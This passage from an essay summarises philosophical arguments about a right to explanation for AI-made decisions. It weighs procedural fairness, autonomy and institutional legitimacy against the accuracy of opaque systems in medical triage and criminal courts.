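People may be entitled to an explanation even if it does not make decisions more accurate. One opposing view, which Buijsman links to John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, is that a procedure is just if it reaches the right result often enough, so an accurate but opaque system could be acceptable. Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie argue that a fair procedure requires more. For example, a defendant should have the chance to present evidence even if the court would reach the right verdict without it.

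Buijsman describes several arguments for extending this idea to AI. Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on informed self-advocacy. She argues that people need to understand the rules that affect them to pursue their goals, and need reasons for past decisions to get mistakes corrected. Vaassen argues that unexplained decisions make it harder for people to shape their lives according to their own aims. Chan holds that respecting a patient's dignity and autonomy requires being able to explain a diagnosis or recommended treatment.

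Seth Lazar argues that AI systems can give the institutions that use them new power over people, and that this power needs to be legitimate even when they use it for good ends. A court could detain the right defendants and still treat them wrongly if none of them could find out why they were detained.

Some of these aims may not require an explanation of each decision. Buijsman discusses proposals to publish a system's goals, error rates and biases, along with evidence on how well its human oversight works. People could then object to the system as a whole. If the published information revealed the score's weakness, it would help the man with diabetes more than the explanations in the table. It would not tell him what happened in his own case.

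These arguments are harder to apply when an explainable system makes more mistakes than an opaque one. Suppose an opaque triage system overlooks 10 urgent patients a year and an explainable one overlooks 14. Respect for autonomy does not obviously justify overlooking four more patients, especially since people in an emergency can do little with an explanation while they wait. The case for requiring explanations is stronger in criminal courts, where the state can imprison people who cannot choose another judge, and where defendants can use the reasons for a decision to appeal.
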